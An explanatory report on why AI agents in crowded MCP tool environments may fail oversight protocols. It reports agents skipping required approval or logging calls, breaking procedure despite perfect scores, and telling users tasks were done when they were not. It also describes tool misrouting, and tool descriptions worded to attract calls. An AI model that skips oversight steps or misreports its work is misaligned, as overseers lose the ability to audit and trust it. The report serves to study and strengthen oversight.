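# How crowded tool environments affect AI agents' compliance with oversight protocols

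## How agents receive, choose and call tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it (the scaffold) carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Each action is a call to a tool, a function that might query a database, make a payment or send an email. Most tools help the agent do its task, but oversight tools help the people responsible for the agent supervise it, by recording an action, requesting approval or running a safety check. A company that deploys an agent can give it these tools along with an oversight protocol, a rule that the agent must log, check or obtain approval for specified actions. How well the protocol works depends on how reliably the agent calls those tools. An agent may have hundreds of tools from suppliers that don't coordinate with one another, some with the same or similar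 names, and other software may change a call after the model has written it. The reliability of oversight calls under these conditions depends partly on the model and partly on the software that connects it to its tools.

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent can issue refunds, an example also used in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. The agent's instructions contain a protocol that tells it to call `request_approval` before any refund and `log_action` after it. Both are required calls, meaning that the protocol demands them even if the refund would go through without them. A customer writes that the mug in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the €38 back.

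### From a server's list to a running tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agent applications. The project's overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the application as a host that creates one client for each server it connects to. Suppose the retailer's application connects to a shop server, which offers `issue_refund`, and an oversight server, which offers `request_approval` and `log_action`.

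Each client begins by sending its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. A definition consists chiefly of a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. The one for `log_action` might read:

```json
{
  "name": "log_action",
  "description": "Record a refund in the audit log. Call after every refund.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
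      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
      "approval_id": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "approval_id"]
  }
}
```

The application then merges the servers' tool lists into a single registry for the agent. The pseudo-code in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* does this by looping through the clients and appending each server's tools to one list. Servers may add or withdraw tools during a conversation, so the registry can change. They can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but the protocol does not guarantee that every notice arrives.

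Next the definitions enter the model's context, the text that the model reads before it responds. OpenAI's interface injects them into the system message, and Anthropic's *Define tools* says that its interface similarly builds a system prompt from them. The model receives only the definitions, not the code behind them, so a `log_action` that writes to the audit database and one that writes to a scratch file look the same if their definitions match. To save space in the context, some applications load definitions on demand, as OpenAI's *Tool search* describes, and show the model only those that a search returns.

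The model can then call a tool by writing its name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", and under OpenAI's default setting the model may make no call, one call or several. A developer can force a particular call, but by default only a sentence in the instructions, and perhaps another in the tool's description, marks `request_approval` as compulsory.

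Writing the call does not carry it out. "The model never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The scaffold reads the name, finds the server that offers the tool, sends it a `tools/call` request, places the result in the context and asks the model to continue. The loop goes on for as long as the model's responses contain tool calls for the scaffold to run, and it normally ends when the model gives a final answer. Leaving out their metadata fields, the requests and results of a compliant run are these:

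```jsonc
// oversight server
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "request_approval",
   "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 38.00,
                 "reason": "item arrived broken"}}}
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Approved: apr_902"}],
   "isError": false}}

// shop server
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
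 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 38.00}}}
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Refund issued"}],
   "isError": false}}

// oversight server
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "log_action",
   "arguments": {"order_id": "4417", "amount": 38.00,
                 "approval_id": "apr_902"}}}
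{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Entry written"}],
   "isError": false}}
```

The model then tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and the loop ends.

Neither server could have checked this sequence from the messages it received. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* sets out a design in which a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The shop server received an order number and an amount, but nothing showing an approval. The oversight server had information about the refund only because the model reported it. The full order of events is in the model's context and in whatever records the host keeps.

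### Oversight by the model's choice and oversight by the scaffold

In the run above, oversight happened because the model chose to make two calls that the refund itself did not need. The retailer could instead use a hook, which is code that the scaffold runs automatically at a set point, such as before or after a tool call. In its guide to hooks for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic recommends them for actions that must always happen, "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". A hook that runs before `issue_refund` could block the refund until a manager approves it, and a hook that runs afterwards could write the log entry. Both would work even if nothing in the model's context mentioned them.

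Such checks can also run in a gateway, a program that sits between the client and the servers. MetaMCP's *Architecture* shows a gateway that collects the servers' tool lists, applies its own processing and sends the client a merged list. The client's calls also go through the gateway. In the July 2026 version of MCP, HTTP requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can route or authorise a call without opening its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol also recommends, but does not require, that clients log tool usage for audit and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations (Model Context Protocol), so a client that keeps no log can still conform.

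*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a study of tools that return wrong data without an error message, provides some evidence that it matters whether the model or the scaffold makes a decision. An agent with no safeguard gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs. Attaching a warning to suspect results barely helped, since the agent still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of the runs that got a warning. When the scaffold decided what happened to a failed result, the outcome depended far less on the model. The experiment used ordinary data tools, so applying its findings to logging and approval is an inference. It seems reasonable, because the model can ignore an instruction to call `log_action` just as it can ignore a warning.

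Oversight performed by the scaffold also has gaps. Hooks commonly select calls by tool name, and Anthropic cautions that a hook on the file-editing tools will miss files that Claude changes through shell commands. Likewise, a hook on `issue_refund` would miss a refund that the agent made through a general payments tool. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's own servers, and the provider then usually reports the call to the application only after it has happened. A hook can also copy the order number and amount into a log, but the retailer still depends on the model to write down the agent's reason for the refund.

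### Four ways the refund example can fail

If the retailer keeps the oversight tools and leaves the calls to the model, the simplest failure is omission. The model issues the refund and answers the customer without calling `log_action`, or calls `issue_refund` without asking for approval. The scaffold ran every call it received, so the failure occurred because the model chose not to make the call. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports 11 instances in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did arithmetic in its reply although its instructions required a calculator tool. A calculator isn't an oversight tool, but as with `log_action`, the task can succeed without it. In an example closer to oversight, o4-mini altered customers' accounts 7 times without the identity check that the procedure required. Both models are now old, but *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026)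 reports a variant in the newer GPT-5, which sometimes promised an action once the customer had confirmed it and then never issued the call.

Suppose the retailer then adds an analytics server with a tool named `log_event`, which "records an action or event". After the refund, the model calls `log_event` instead of `log_action`. The call succeeds and the audit log stays empty. The model chose the wrong tool, but both were plausible, and the developers of the two servers had no reason to coordinate. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for the general problem, in which reasonable tools can make an agent less effective when they are present together. The paper lists more than twenty similar names for web search tools, including `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`. It gives no such list for logging tools, so the example of a model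 confusing `log_event` with `log_action` extrapolates from ordinary tools.

If the analytics server also calls its tool `log_action`, the agent faces a tool-name collision. MCP recommends that names be unique within a server and leaves collisions between servers to the client. In its pseudo-code, the scaffold looks up the server by tool name alone. Suppose a scaffold keeps only one server per name, and the analytics server, connected last, has replaced the audit server. The model can then read the audit tool's description and write a valid call to `log_action`, but the call goes to analytics. This misrouting results from how the scaffold merges and looks up tools. The model can't prevent it, because a call contains a name and arguments but no field for the intended server. Microsoft notes that OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when two servers share a tool name, and that Claude Code adds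 a prefix to each. Misrouting also tends to be noticeable when the two tools take different arguments, since the wrong server will probably reject the call, but it can go unnoticed when the arguments are compatible.

A call can also reach the right server with the wrong contents. Suppose the retailer installs a third-party privacy hook that replaces anything that looks like a customer or order number with "[removed]" before each call. The model wrote order 4417, but the hook replaced the number, so the audit log now records a €38 refund on order "[removed]". Claude Code lets hooks rewrite arguments like this, and when several hooks rewrite the same call, the last one to finish determines the arguments. Schema validation doesn't catch the error, because "[removed]" is a valid string. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong arguments that satisfy the schema.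 Agents failed two thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved, and they rarely repeated the call with the right value. Those were ordinary tools whose results the agent needed. A wrong log entry affects nothing the agent will use later, so there is even less to prompt a correction.

All of these failures can occur without any intent to evade oversight. Sharma and colleagues use "willful disobedience" to describe a pattern in the call records, and suggest that an agent that skips the calculator may be treating the call as unnecessary and saving time or tokens. When misrouting or a hook causes the failure, the model has followed the protocol, so retraining it or rewording its instructions will not help.

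An investigator often cannot tell from the audit log alone which failure occurred, because omission, a call to `log_event` and misrouting all leave the same gap. The scaffold's own record of calls can distinguish them if it is detailed enough. It has to name the server as well as the tool, or misrouting will look like compliance. It also has to keep the arguments both as the model wrote them and as the server received them, or nobody can trace the "[removed]" to the hook.

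### Why a missing log entry goes unnoticed

A missing `log_action` call is harder to notice than a failed `issue_refund` call, which leaves the customer without the money and complaining. If the agent never calls `log_action`, the customer still has the €38, the shop's database shows the refund, and nobody in the conversation is waiting for anything. No error message appears, since only a call can return an error. The omission is even harder to detect because logging comes last, after the agent has done everything the customer asked for. An ordinary loop ends whenever the model gives its final answer, so it can't distinguish an agent that has finished from one that has stopped a call too early.

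Tests that score outcomes have the same weakness. In τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent finally tells the customer. Sharma and colleagues describe a run in which a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate flight bookings. The agent cancelled the right two and earned a perfect score, but it never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations, which was a step in the plan that the researchers' checking tool had derived for the task. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. That figure exaggerates the danger, because the most common violation across all the Claude runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which is usually harmless. Cao and colleagues found hidden violations in 27–78% of three newer models'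 successful runs, but they counted false statements to customers as well as breaches of procedure. Both studies show that a correct end state is poor evidence that the agent followed the procedure, but neither measured how often log entries go missing.

The agent's own account is not much more reliable. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) documents a run in which an agent told the user that a flight booking was complete and entered both flights in a calendar as "confirmed" without verifying the booking. Another agent wrote in an email that it had attached the employee handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment. A refund agent's assurance that it has "issued and logged" a refund deserves the same caution.

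The gap starts to matter weeks later, when a customer disputes a payment or an auditor asks who approved the refunds above some limit. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that people should be able to reconstruct what an agent did, check it against policy and trace it to the component responsible, and that existing records often omit or poorly represent approvals, retries and handovers between agents. A blank in the refund log could mean that no refund took place, that the agent never logged one, or that the entry went to another server. An auditor who relies on the log will undercount refunds, and the missing ones will come from the runs in which the protocol failed. If someone thinks to check, they can find the missing refunds by comparing the log with the payment system's records.

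## Name collisions in public registries and deployed clients

The surveys of public MCP servers measure overlap among tools in general but do not count name collisions between logging or approval tools. Users of the code editor Cursor have documented what happens when an agent has two tools with the same name.

### How much the tools in public registries overlap

In the newest and largest survey, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) collected server listings from 17 marketplaces, reduced them to 124,267 separate projects and extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions from the source code without running the servers. They then used language models and text-similarity scores to sort the tools into 58,915 capabilities. Of the tools they could place, 98.5% shared a capability with at least one other tool, and 74.1%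 with at least twenty. One capability, sending an email through Gmail, contains 18 tools from different servers, including `gmail_send`, `send_via_gmail` and `send_gmail_message`. In a check of the sorting on 200 tools, 85% of pairs from the same capability did the same job. The survey measures overlap in function and does not count how many tools have exactly the same name.

A much smaller sample suggests that tools that do the same job usually have different names or descriptions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the locally installed JavaScript servers in the official MCP registry, got 195 of them running and compared the names and descriptions of their 2,766 tools. No tool closely resembled one on another server. The comparison counted shared words in the name and description together, so two tools called `search` would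 count as different if their descriptions differed. This is somewhat reassuring for agents, because the model can normally use descriptions to distinguish tools with the same name, but a client that looks tools up by name alone cannot.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 10,831 servers, reports repeated tool names in 7,894 cases, or about 73%. But its label covers names that overlap in meaning as well as identical ones. In the procedure the paper describes, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, compares one tool's description with that tool's code, so it has no list of other servers' tools to check against. The figure is better evidence that developers like generic names, such as `read_file` and `get_data`, than of how often names collide.

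Microsoft's survey of 1,470 servers, from the summer of 2025, still provides the clearest count of identical names. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry with more than 7,000, and picked popular entries by hand from a second registry, Docker MCP Hub. They launched each server and ran MCP Interviewer, which retrieves a server's list of tools and then tests them. They dropped servers that were empty or would not start and merged those with identical features, which left 1,470.

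In this catalogue, 775 tools had colliding names, roughly 6% of the 12,643 tools whose argument schemas the researchers measured. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` with 11 each, `list_tables` with 10, `update_task`, `generate_image` and `send_message` with 9 each, and `execute_command`, `list_tasks` and `search_files` with 8 each. These ten names account for only 115 of the 775 tools, so most collisions involve less common names that a few servers share. Some of the ten also do more than fetch information. A misdirected `execute_command` is more serious than a misdirected `search`, which wastes time, because it runs a command on the wrong machine.

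Most of the servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256, and the next ten each offered more than 100. In Afsar's random sample a year later, the median server offered 8 tools and the largest offered 300. A single server can therefore crowd an agent's registry.

The similar names for web search tools on Microsoft's list pose a different problem. The names are all distinct, so a client can route every call as written, but the model may choose the wrong tool. Names like `brave_web_search` and `duckduckgo_web_search` identify a supplier, while `web_search`, `search_web` and `search_web_tool` leave the model with only the descriptions to go by. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) offered five models a second server's lookalike tool. Some picked the wrong supplier and others asked the user.

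### What a count of servers leaves out

Two servers that both offer `search` conflict only if someone connects both to the same agent. Microsoft counted names in directories rather than in people's installations, so many of the 32 `search` tools may never be connected to the same agent. But people don't choose servers at random. A programmer who connects GitHub may well connect a second issue tracker, and issue trackers tend to have tools named `create_issue` and `list_issues`. The count could therefore overstate or understate the practical risk.

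The researchers also excluded the most extreme case when they merged servers with identical features. If someone connects the same server twice, once for each of two accounts, every tool name collides. Several of the Cursor users whose reports appear below had done this.

Authorisation also limited the survey, because many of the most popular servers require a login. The researchers could often read such a server's tool list but could test its tools only in part. A survey that depends on launching servers can miss many of them. In Afsar's sample of 400, 37.5% never started and another 13.3% needed credentials. Companies also probably keep their own approval and audit servers private, so public directories would not list them. The directories change quickly too. The official registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in 39 days during the summer of 2026.

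### Errors without an error flag

Microsoft's program read tool lists and also tested the tools. For each server, GPT-4.1 wrote a test plan that called every tool at least once, and the program recorded the results. MCP servers can mark a failed call with an `isError` flag, but many left the flag at false and put the error in the text of the result. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) of 5,983 results without an error flag contained an error. Some of the messages were barely intelligible, such as "error: job" from a web search tool and "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." from an academic search tool.

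The 59% doesn't measure how often tools fail in normal use, because GPT-4.1 invented the test calls and a server without its credentials will fail at requests that would work for a paying customer. Microsoft also doesn't report how often GPT-4.1 judged correctly. But even if it was wrong in many cases, servers still often return errors that software would treat as successes if it read only the flag.

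The survey does not single out logging tools, so their case is an inference, though the flag works in the same way for every MCP tool. Suppose the audit database is down when the refund agent calls `log_action`, and the oversight server returns this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "error: audit database unavailable"}],
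  "isError": false}}
```

A scaffold that checks only `isError` will count the call as a success. Its record will show that the right tool ran on the right server and finished normally, so an investigator searching it for omitted or misrouted calls will find none. The only remaining safeguard is the model, which has to read the text of the result and act on it but has little reason to, since it has already paid the customer.

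The model should notice an unflagged error from `request_approval` more easily, because the result contains no approval number. The error would still do harm if the retailer had written a check that allowed a refund after any unflagged result from that tool.

### Misrouted calls in Cursor

In Easterbrook and Payne's talk *Tool-space Interference*, Tyler Payne, who worked on the Microsoft survey, explains that model providers' interfaces reject a request containing two tools with the same name. Clients therefore have to rename such tools before sending them to the model, and each client does this differently. Cursor adds the server's name to the front, so two tools called `list_issues` become `mcp_github_list_issues` and `mcp_linear_list_issues`. When the model calls one of them, Cursor has to turn the long name back into a server and a tool, and users found that this step went wrong.

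An early case appears in the forum thread *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, about version 0.48.2. The user had connected one server for GitHub and another for the note-taking program Obsidian, and both offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. Calls meant for Obsidian failed with an error that the `owner` parameter was missing. Only GitHub's tool requires that parameter, so the calls had evidently gone to GitHub.

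*MCP tools with name conflicts aren't routed correctly* describes another user's experiment on version 0.49.6. With GitHub first in the configuration file, calls to `list_issues` on Linear, an issue tracker, went to GitHub. With the order reversed, GitHub's calls went to Linear. The agent correctly chose `mcp_github_list_issues` but received Linear's issues. It noticed the error, called the same tool again, received Linear's issues again, and told the user that it couldn't force the right result.

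Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, reproduced the fault under controlled conditions. They connected two servers that each offered a `send_email` tool. In OpenAI's log of the exchange, the model chose the second server's tool, but Cursor ran the first server's. They also tested Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop, and attribute the fault to Cursor alone. When they reported it to Cursor's security address, the company acknowledged the behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

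The fault was still present in version 2.0.43, built on 30 October 2025. *MCP Server Tool Collision* describes a user's call to `list_tables` on the database service Airtable, with an argument named `base_id`. Cursor applied the schema for a tool of the same name from Supabase, another database service, and rejected `base_id` as unrecognised. Because the two tools took different arguments, the mistake at least produced a visible error, as it did for the Obsidian and Linear users.

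In *MCP Tool Routing Ignores Server Name*, a user of version 2.2.44 had connected the same server twice, for two accounts at the data warehouse Snowflake. Both connections offered `run_snowflake_query` with identical arguments, so any query that was valid for one account's tool was valid for the other's, and the user got no error. The user discovered the fault by sending each connection a query that returns the name of the current account, and both returned the same name.

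### The suspected cause, the workarounds and the fix

The most detailed diagnosis comes from *CRITICAL BUG*, a report by a user who ran commands with full administrator rights on several machines. The user reported that Cursor 2.0.60 sent commands for the second machine to the first, and suspected that it was storing the bare tool name somewhere instead of the full name, which includes the server. Cursor's naming scheme would also make a lost server name hard to recover. It joins the parts with underscores, but server names may contain underscores too, so `mcp_shop_audit_log_action` could mean the tool `log_action` on a server called `shop_audit` or the tool `audit_log_action` on a server called `shop`. The user pointed out that a client never needs to split the name if it keeps a table of full names and raises an error on duplicates.

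The following lines are a reconstruction from the users' reports and not Cursor's own code, but a lookup like this would behave as they describe:

```python
def find_server(intended_server, tool_name, servers):
    for server in servers:              # in configuration-file order
        if tool_name in server.tools:   # intended_server is never checked
            return server
```

A Cursor staff member replied that the user's analysis "looks accurate", pointed to the Airtable case as a second instance and escalated the problem. The reply only agrees with a user's guess and is not a published diagnosis, although Li and Gao's trace fits that guess well. The staff member suggested running one MCP server at a time or renaming the servers. If Cursor was matching on the bare tool name, renaming the servers would not have helped. The user instead added `_linux` to one tool's name, which worked,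 and staff recommended renaming the tool to the Snowflake user.

There is good evidence that Cursor has fixed the fault for local servers, but none that it has for remote ones. In the Snowflake thread, staff called it a known issue, and in early January 2026 users reported that version 2.3.21 routed calls correctly. Then a developer who had connected a separate server for each customer reported in *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system* that version 2.3.34 still sent every call to one customer's server. Staff replied that 2.3.21 had fixed the bug, but that everyone who had confirmed this was using local servers, whereas the developer's were remote. Another user, for whom 2.3 worked, wondered whether the model was choosing the wrong server. That explanation does not fit the complaint in *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools*, where a user of version 2.3.41 saw the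 editor name one server while a different one ran the call. Staff answered that this "should be fixed in version 2.4", but no user in the thread confirmed that it was.

Other clients have failed more visibly. The July release notes for Zed (2025), another code editor, list a fix for tools that did not work when two servers gave them the same name. The automation program n8n stops with the message "You have multiple tools with the same name", as a user complains in *Resolving Tools Name Conflicts with Multiple MCP Node in AI Agent*. Stopping is inconvenient, but it prevents the agent from sending a call to the wrong tool.

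In *I Wired 8 MCP Servers Into One Claude Agent*, the developer Imoto reports that 22% of calls in everyday use went to the wrong server. The set-up had 87 tools, including three pairs that shared the names `search`, `create_issue` and `list_files`. One issue meant for GitHub, which contained details of a private database, ended up in a client's project on Linear. The 22% figure is anecdotal, because Imoto measured it on a single set-up and does not give the number of calls or say whether the percentage covers every call or only those to the six colliding tools. Imoto's explanation also seems to conflict with other evidence. According to Imoto, Claude's applications keep one flat list in which the last server to load takes precedence, but Microsoft reports that Claude Code adds prefixes, and Li and Gao did not find the fault in Claude Desktop. Different versions might explain the conflict.

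### Two servers that both offer `log_action`

None of the Cursor users reported a misrouted logging or approval call, so the fault's effect on an oversight protocol has to be inferred. The inference is fairly safe because the lookup ignores what a tool does. Suppose the retailer's client has the same fault, its configuration file lists the analytics server before the oversight server, and both offer `log_action`. After a refund, the model calls `mcp_oversight_log_action`, as its instructions require. The client ignores the server's name, finds `log_action` on the analytics server and sends the call there.

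If the analytics tool rejects the arguments, retrying won't help, because the second call goes to the same tool. If it accepts them, it stores the entry with the analytics data and returns a success message. The misrouting would happen after every refund, because the order of the servers determines which tool receives the call, and that order doesn't change. An empty audit log is easier to spot than one with occasional gaps, provided someone opens it. Moving the oversight server to the top of the file would restore the audit entries, but analytics events would then end up in the audit log too.

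A retailer that connects both a live oversight server and a test copy has the same problem as the Snowflake user. The two servers have identical tools, so a call sent to the wrong one won't fail for having the wrong arguments. Log entries could be lost, but false approvals may be a worse problem. Developers might well set up the test copy to approve every request automatically so that their tests can run unattended. If the agent sent its request there, it would receive a plausible approval number and issue the refund, following the protocol exactly even though no manager had seen the request.

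The client's records might not expose the mistake either. In the report on version 2.3.41, the editor displayed the server that the agent meant to use. A call log that takes server names from the same source would show each misrouted call as correctly routed. A server name in the log therefore helps an auditor only if the client takes that name from the connection it actually used.

The workarounds that Cursor's staff suggested suit a programmer better than a company with an oversight protocol. If the retailer ran one server at a time, its agent could issue refunds or log them, but not both. Renaming the audit tool to `log_action_audit` would fix the routing, but only someone who controls the server's code can do that. The agent's instructions would also still tell it to call `log_action`, which would now exist only on the analytics server. Unless the retailer also updated the instructions,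 a careful model could follow them and leave the audit log empty.

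## Experiments on choosing between similar tools

A client that routes every call correctly still sends it to whichever tool the model picked. If the retailer's agent sees both the official `log_action` and an analytics vendor's `log_event`, the audit entry depends on which one the model picks. Several research groups have tested how models choose between similar tools, but only with ordinary ones, such as weather services and email senders. None tested a logging or approval tool, so applying their results to oversight is an inference.

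### Two identical tools

The simplest experiment gives a model two tools that do the same thing. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool calls. Each case pairs a user's request with the one tool needed to answer it. The researchers added a copy of the tool, put a 1 or a 2 at the end of each name, and recorded which one the model called. When the descriptions also matched, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first-listed tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, though it had no good reason to prefer either. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0%.

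GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two tools correctly in 81.0% of cases, so it must have used both in 12.8% and the second alone in only 0.8%. This matters for logging because an agent that writes to both logs keeps the audit log complete, though it leaves an extra entry with the vendor, whereas an agent that picks one may leave the audit log empty.

Both models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. When two tools for placing an order differed only in the name of the tool or its server, all five models chose the first one listed in 92–100% of trials. The researchers turned extended reasoning off or set it to its minimum, and most of the five are not their makers' strongest models,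 so the effect might be weaker in a stronger model that reasons before calling a tool.

Listing order can favor either the first or the second tool. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 nano and mini chose a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first. In an exploratory test with two plain descriptions, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second tool 79% of the time. In the order-placing test by Li and colleagues, the same Claude model chose the first tool every time when only the names differed. The set-ups differed in several ways, including whether the model had to call a tool at all, and nobody has explained the conflicting results. Developers therefore can't ensure that an agent chooses an oversight tool just by listing it first.

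A tool's position in the list matters less when the tools differ in more ways. Li and colleagues also compared two email tools that had different server names, tool names, descriptions and argument names. For the four models with precise estimates, the argument names had a larger effect than position. List order is therefore a problem mainly for exact or near copies, such as a live oversight server and its test copy. Even if the client routes calls correctly, the model might send its approval requests to the test copy just because of its position.

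### Descriptions and argument names

Faghih and colleagues next added a sentence to one of the two tools' descriptions, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. They ran every case with the tools in both orders, so that position could not explain the result. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B used them in 66.9% and 8.5%. The claim also increased the tool's use in all ten models that the researchers went on to test, though by very different amounts. The reasoning model o4-mini never used the original, while ToolACE-2-8B still used it in 18.9% of cases. Rewriting the description in a professional tone barely changed which tool GPT-4.1 or Qwen2.5-7B chose.

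Wang tested the priority claim again with newer models and found that it raised a tool's share by 49 percentage points in GPT-5.4 nano and 38 in GPT-5.4 mini. Praise with no checkable claim worked about as well, raising the tool's share from 53% to 96% in nano and from 47% to 90% in mini.

Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. Nano chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low, such as an email tool capped at 3 recipients for a message to 120, in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. Neither GPT model ever chose a praised tool that lacked the region or language the task needed, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 18% of trials in an exploratory test. The GPT results are mildly encouraging for oversight, because whether a tool writes to the company's audit log is a yes-or-no difference, like whether a weather service covers a region, and the model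 has a fair chance of noticing it if the description mentions it.

Suppliers can also deliberately word their descriptions to attract calls, which makes third-party tool definitions a security concern. But a vendor can draw calls away from the audit log unintentionally by documenting its tool well. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one above, found that servers meeting their standard for descriptions were up to 260% more likely to be selected than equivalent ones. An agent may therefore choose a vendor's tool documented by technical writers over an internal audit tool described in one line.

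Argument names also affect the choice. Li and colleagues took two matching email tools and renamed one argument, `to`, as `recipient_id` in one of them. The five models then chose the renamed tool in only 1–10% of trials. Renaming the argument `receiver` had a much smaller effect, with the models choosing that tool in 35–51% of trials. The preference largely disappeared when both tools described the field in the same words, so the models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an account number rather than an email address.

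Audit tools often require identifiers of this kind. The retailer's `log_action` requires an `approval_id`, while a vendor's logger might require only a `message`, which a model can always supply. If the two tools otherwise look alike, the model could see the vendor's as the better fit for a request to record a refund.

### Preferences among equivalent services

Agents more often choose between different services that do the same job than between copies of one tool, although copies allow a cleaner experiment. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten clusters of five such services from the online marketplace RapidAPI. Each cluster covered one task, such as weather forecasting or translation, and came with 100 requests that any of its five tools could handle. Every model received each request five times, with the list of tools rotated so that each came first once.

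A model with no preference would give each of the *K* tools in a cluster an equal share of the calls, 1/*K*. The researchers measure how far the actual shares are from equal with the total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool *i*. Suppose five weather tools receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the calls. Those shares differ from an equal share of 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 percentage points. The differences add up to 80 points, and δ is half of that, or 0.40. This means 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to make the shares equal. The researchers calculate δ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, then average the two.

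The average scores of the seven models ranged from 0.249 for Qwen3 235B to 0.377 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.347. These scores are high, given that a model that always chose the same tool would average 0.4. It would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, because the rotation moves that tool through every position. A model that always chose the first tool in the list would also average 0.4.

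The average doesn't show whether a model prefers certain positions in the list or certain tools. DeepSeek mostly followed position, scoring 0.504 for positions and 0.249 for tools, whereas Qwen3 235B scored 0.168 and 0.330. Shuffling the list would spread DeepSeek's calls more evenly but would do little about Qwen's preference for particular services. None of the seven models is current, and the newer experiments used other measures, so it is unknown whether newer models score lower.

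To find out what the preferences depended on, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the tool definitions with random text and measured how much the choices changed, again as a total variation distance. Scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their arguments changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices by 0.450. Scrambling only the most popular tool's description changed them by 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools changed them by 0.338. Scrambling only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

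The clusters behind these averages differed widely. In one cluster the swap reversed the popularity of the two tools, and in another it changed very little. Removing the meaning from the descriptions did not make the choices more equal. Gemini's choices became less even, which suggests that the model fell back on preferences unrelated to the tools' described functions.

Training may explain some of those preferences. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on text full of references to one language-identification tool, the tool's share of the model's calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. That text mentioned the tool far more often than ordinary training data would. Still, a retailer's private `log_action` probably appears nowhere in a model's training data, while a popular vendor's logging tool may appear in many tutorials, so the model could choose the vendor's tool more often because it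 is more familiar.

### When only one tool is right

Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a smaller model lists the tools that can handle the request and the software picks one at random, so the agent's model no longer makes the final choice. This cut the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094, and the smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool. The method works well for weather services, because the user gets a forecast whichever tool is picked and the suppliers share the business fairly.

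Only one approval tool satisfies the rule, so approval tools are not interchangeable in this way. If the smaller model judged that both the official `request_approval` and a vendor's `create_approval` could handle an approval request, the random pick would send about half the requests to the vendor, and about 50 of every 100 refunds would go out without the required approval. The measure is also unsuitable here, because an agent that always chose the official tool would follow the protocol perfectly but have a δ of 0.5 for tools, the highest score possible with two tools.

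The remedy would be safe if the smaller model were also given the rule and listed only the official tool, but the random choice would then have only one option. The smaller model could also omit the official tool by mistake. In the researchers' test, it missed 11% of the suitable tools overall and 23% when exactly two were suitable.

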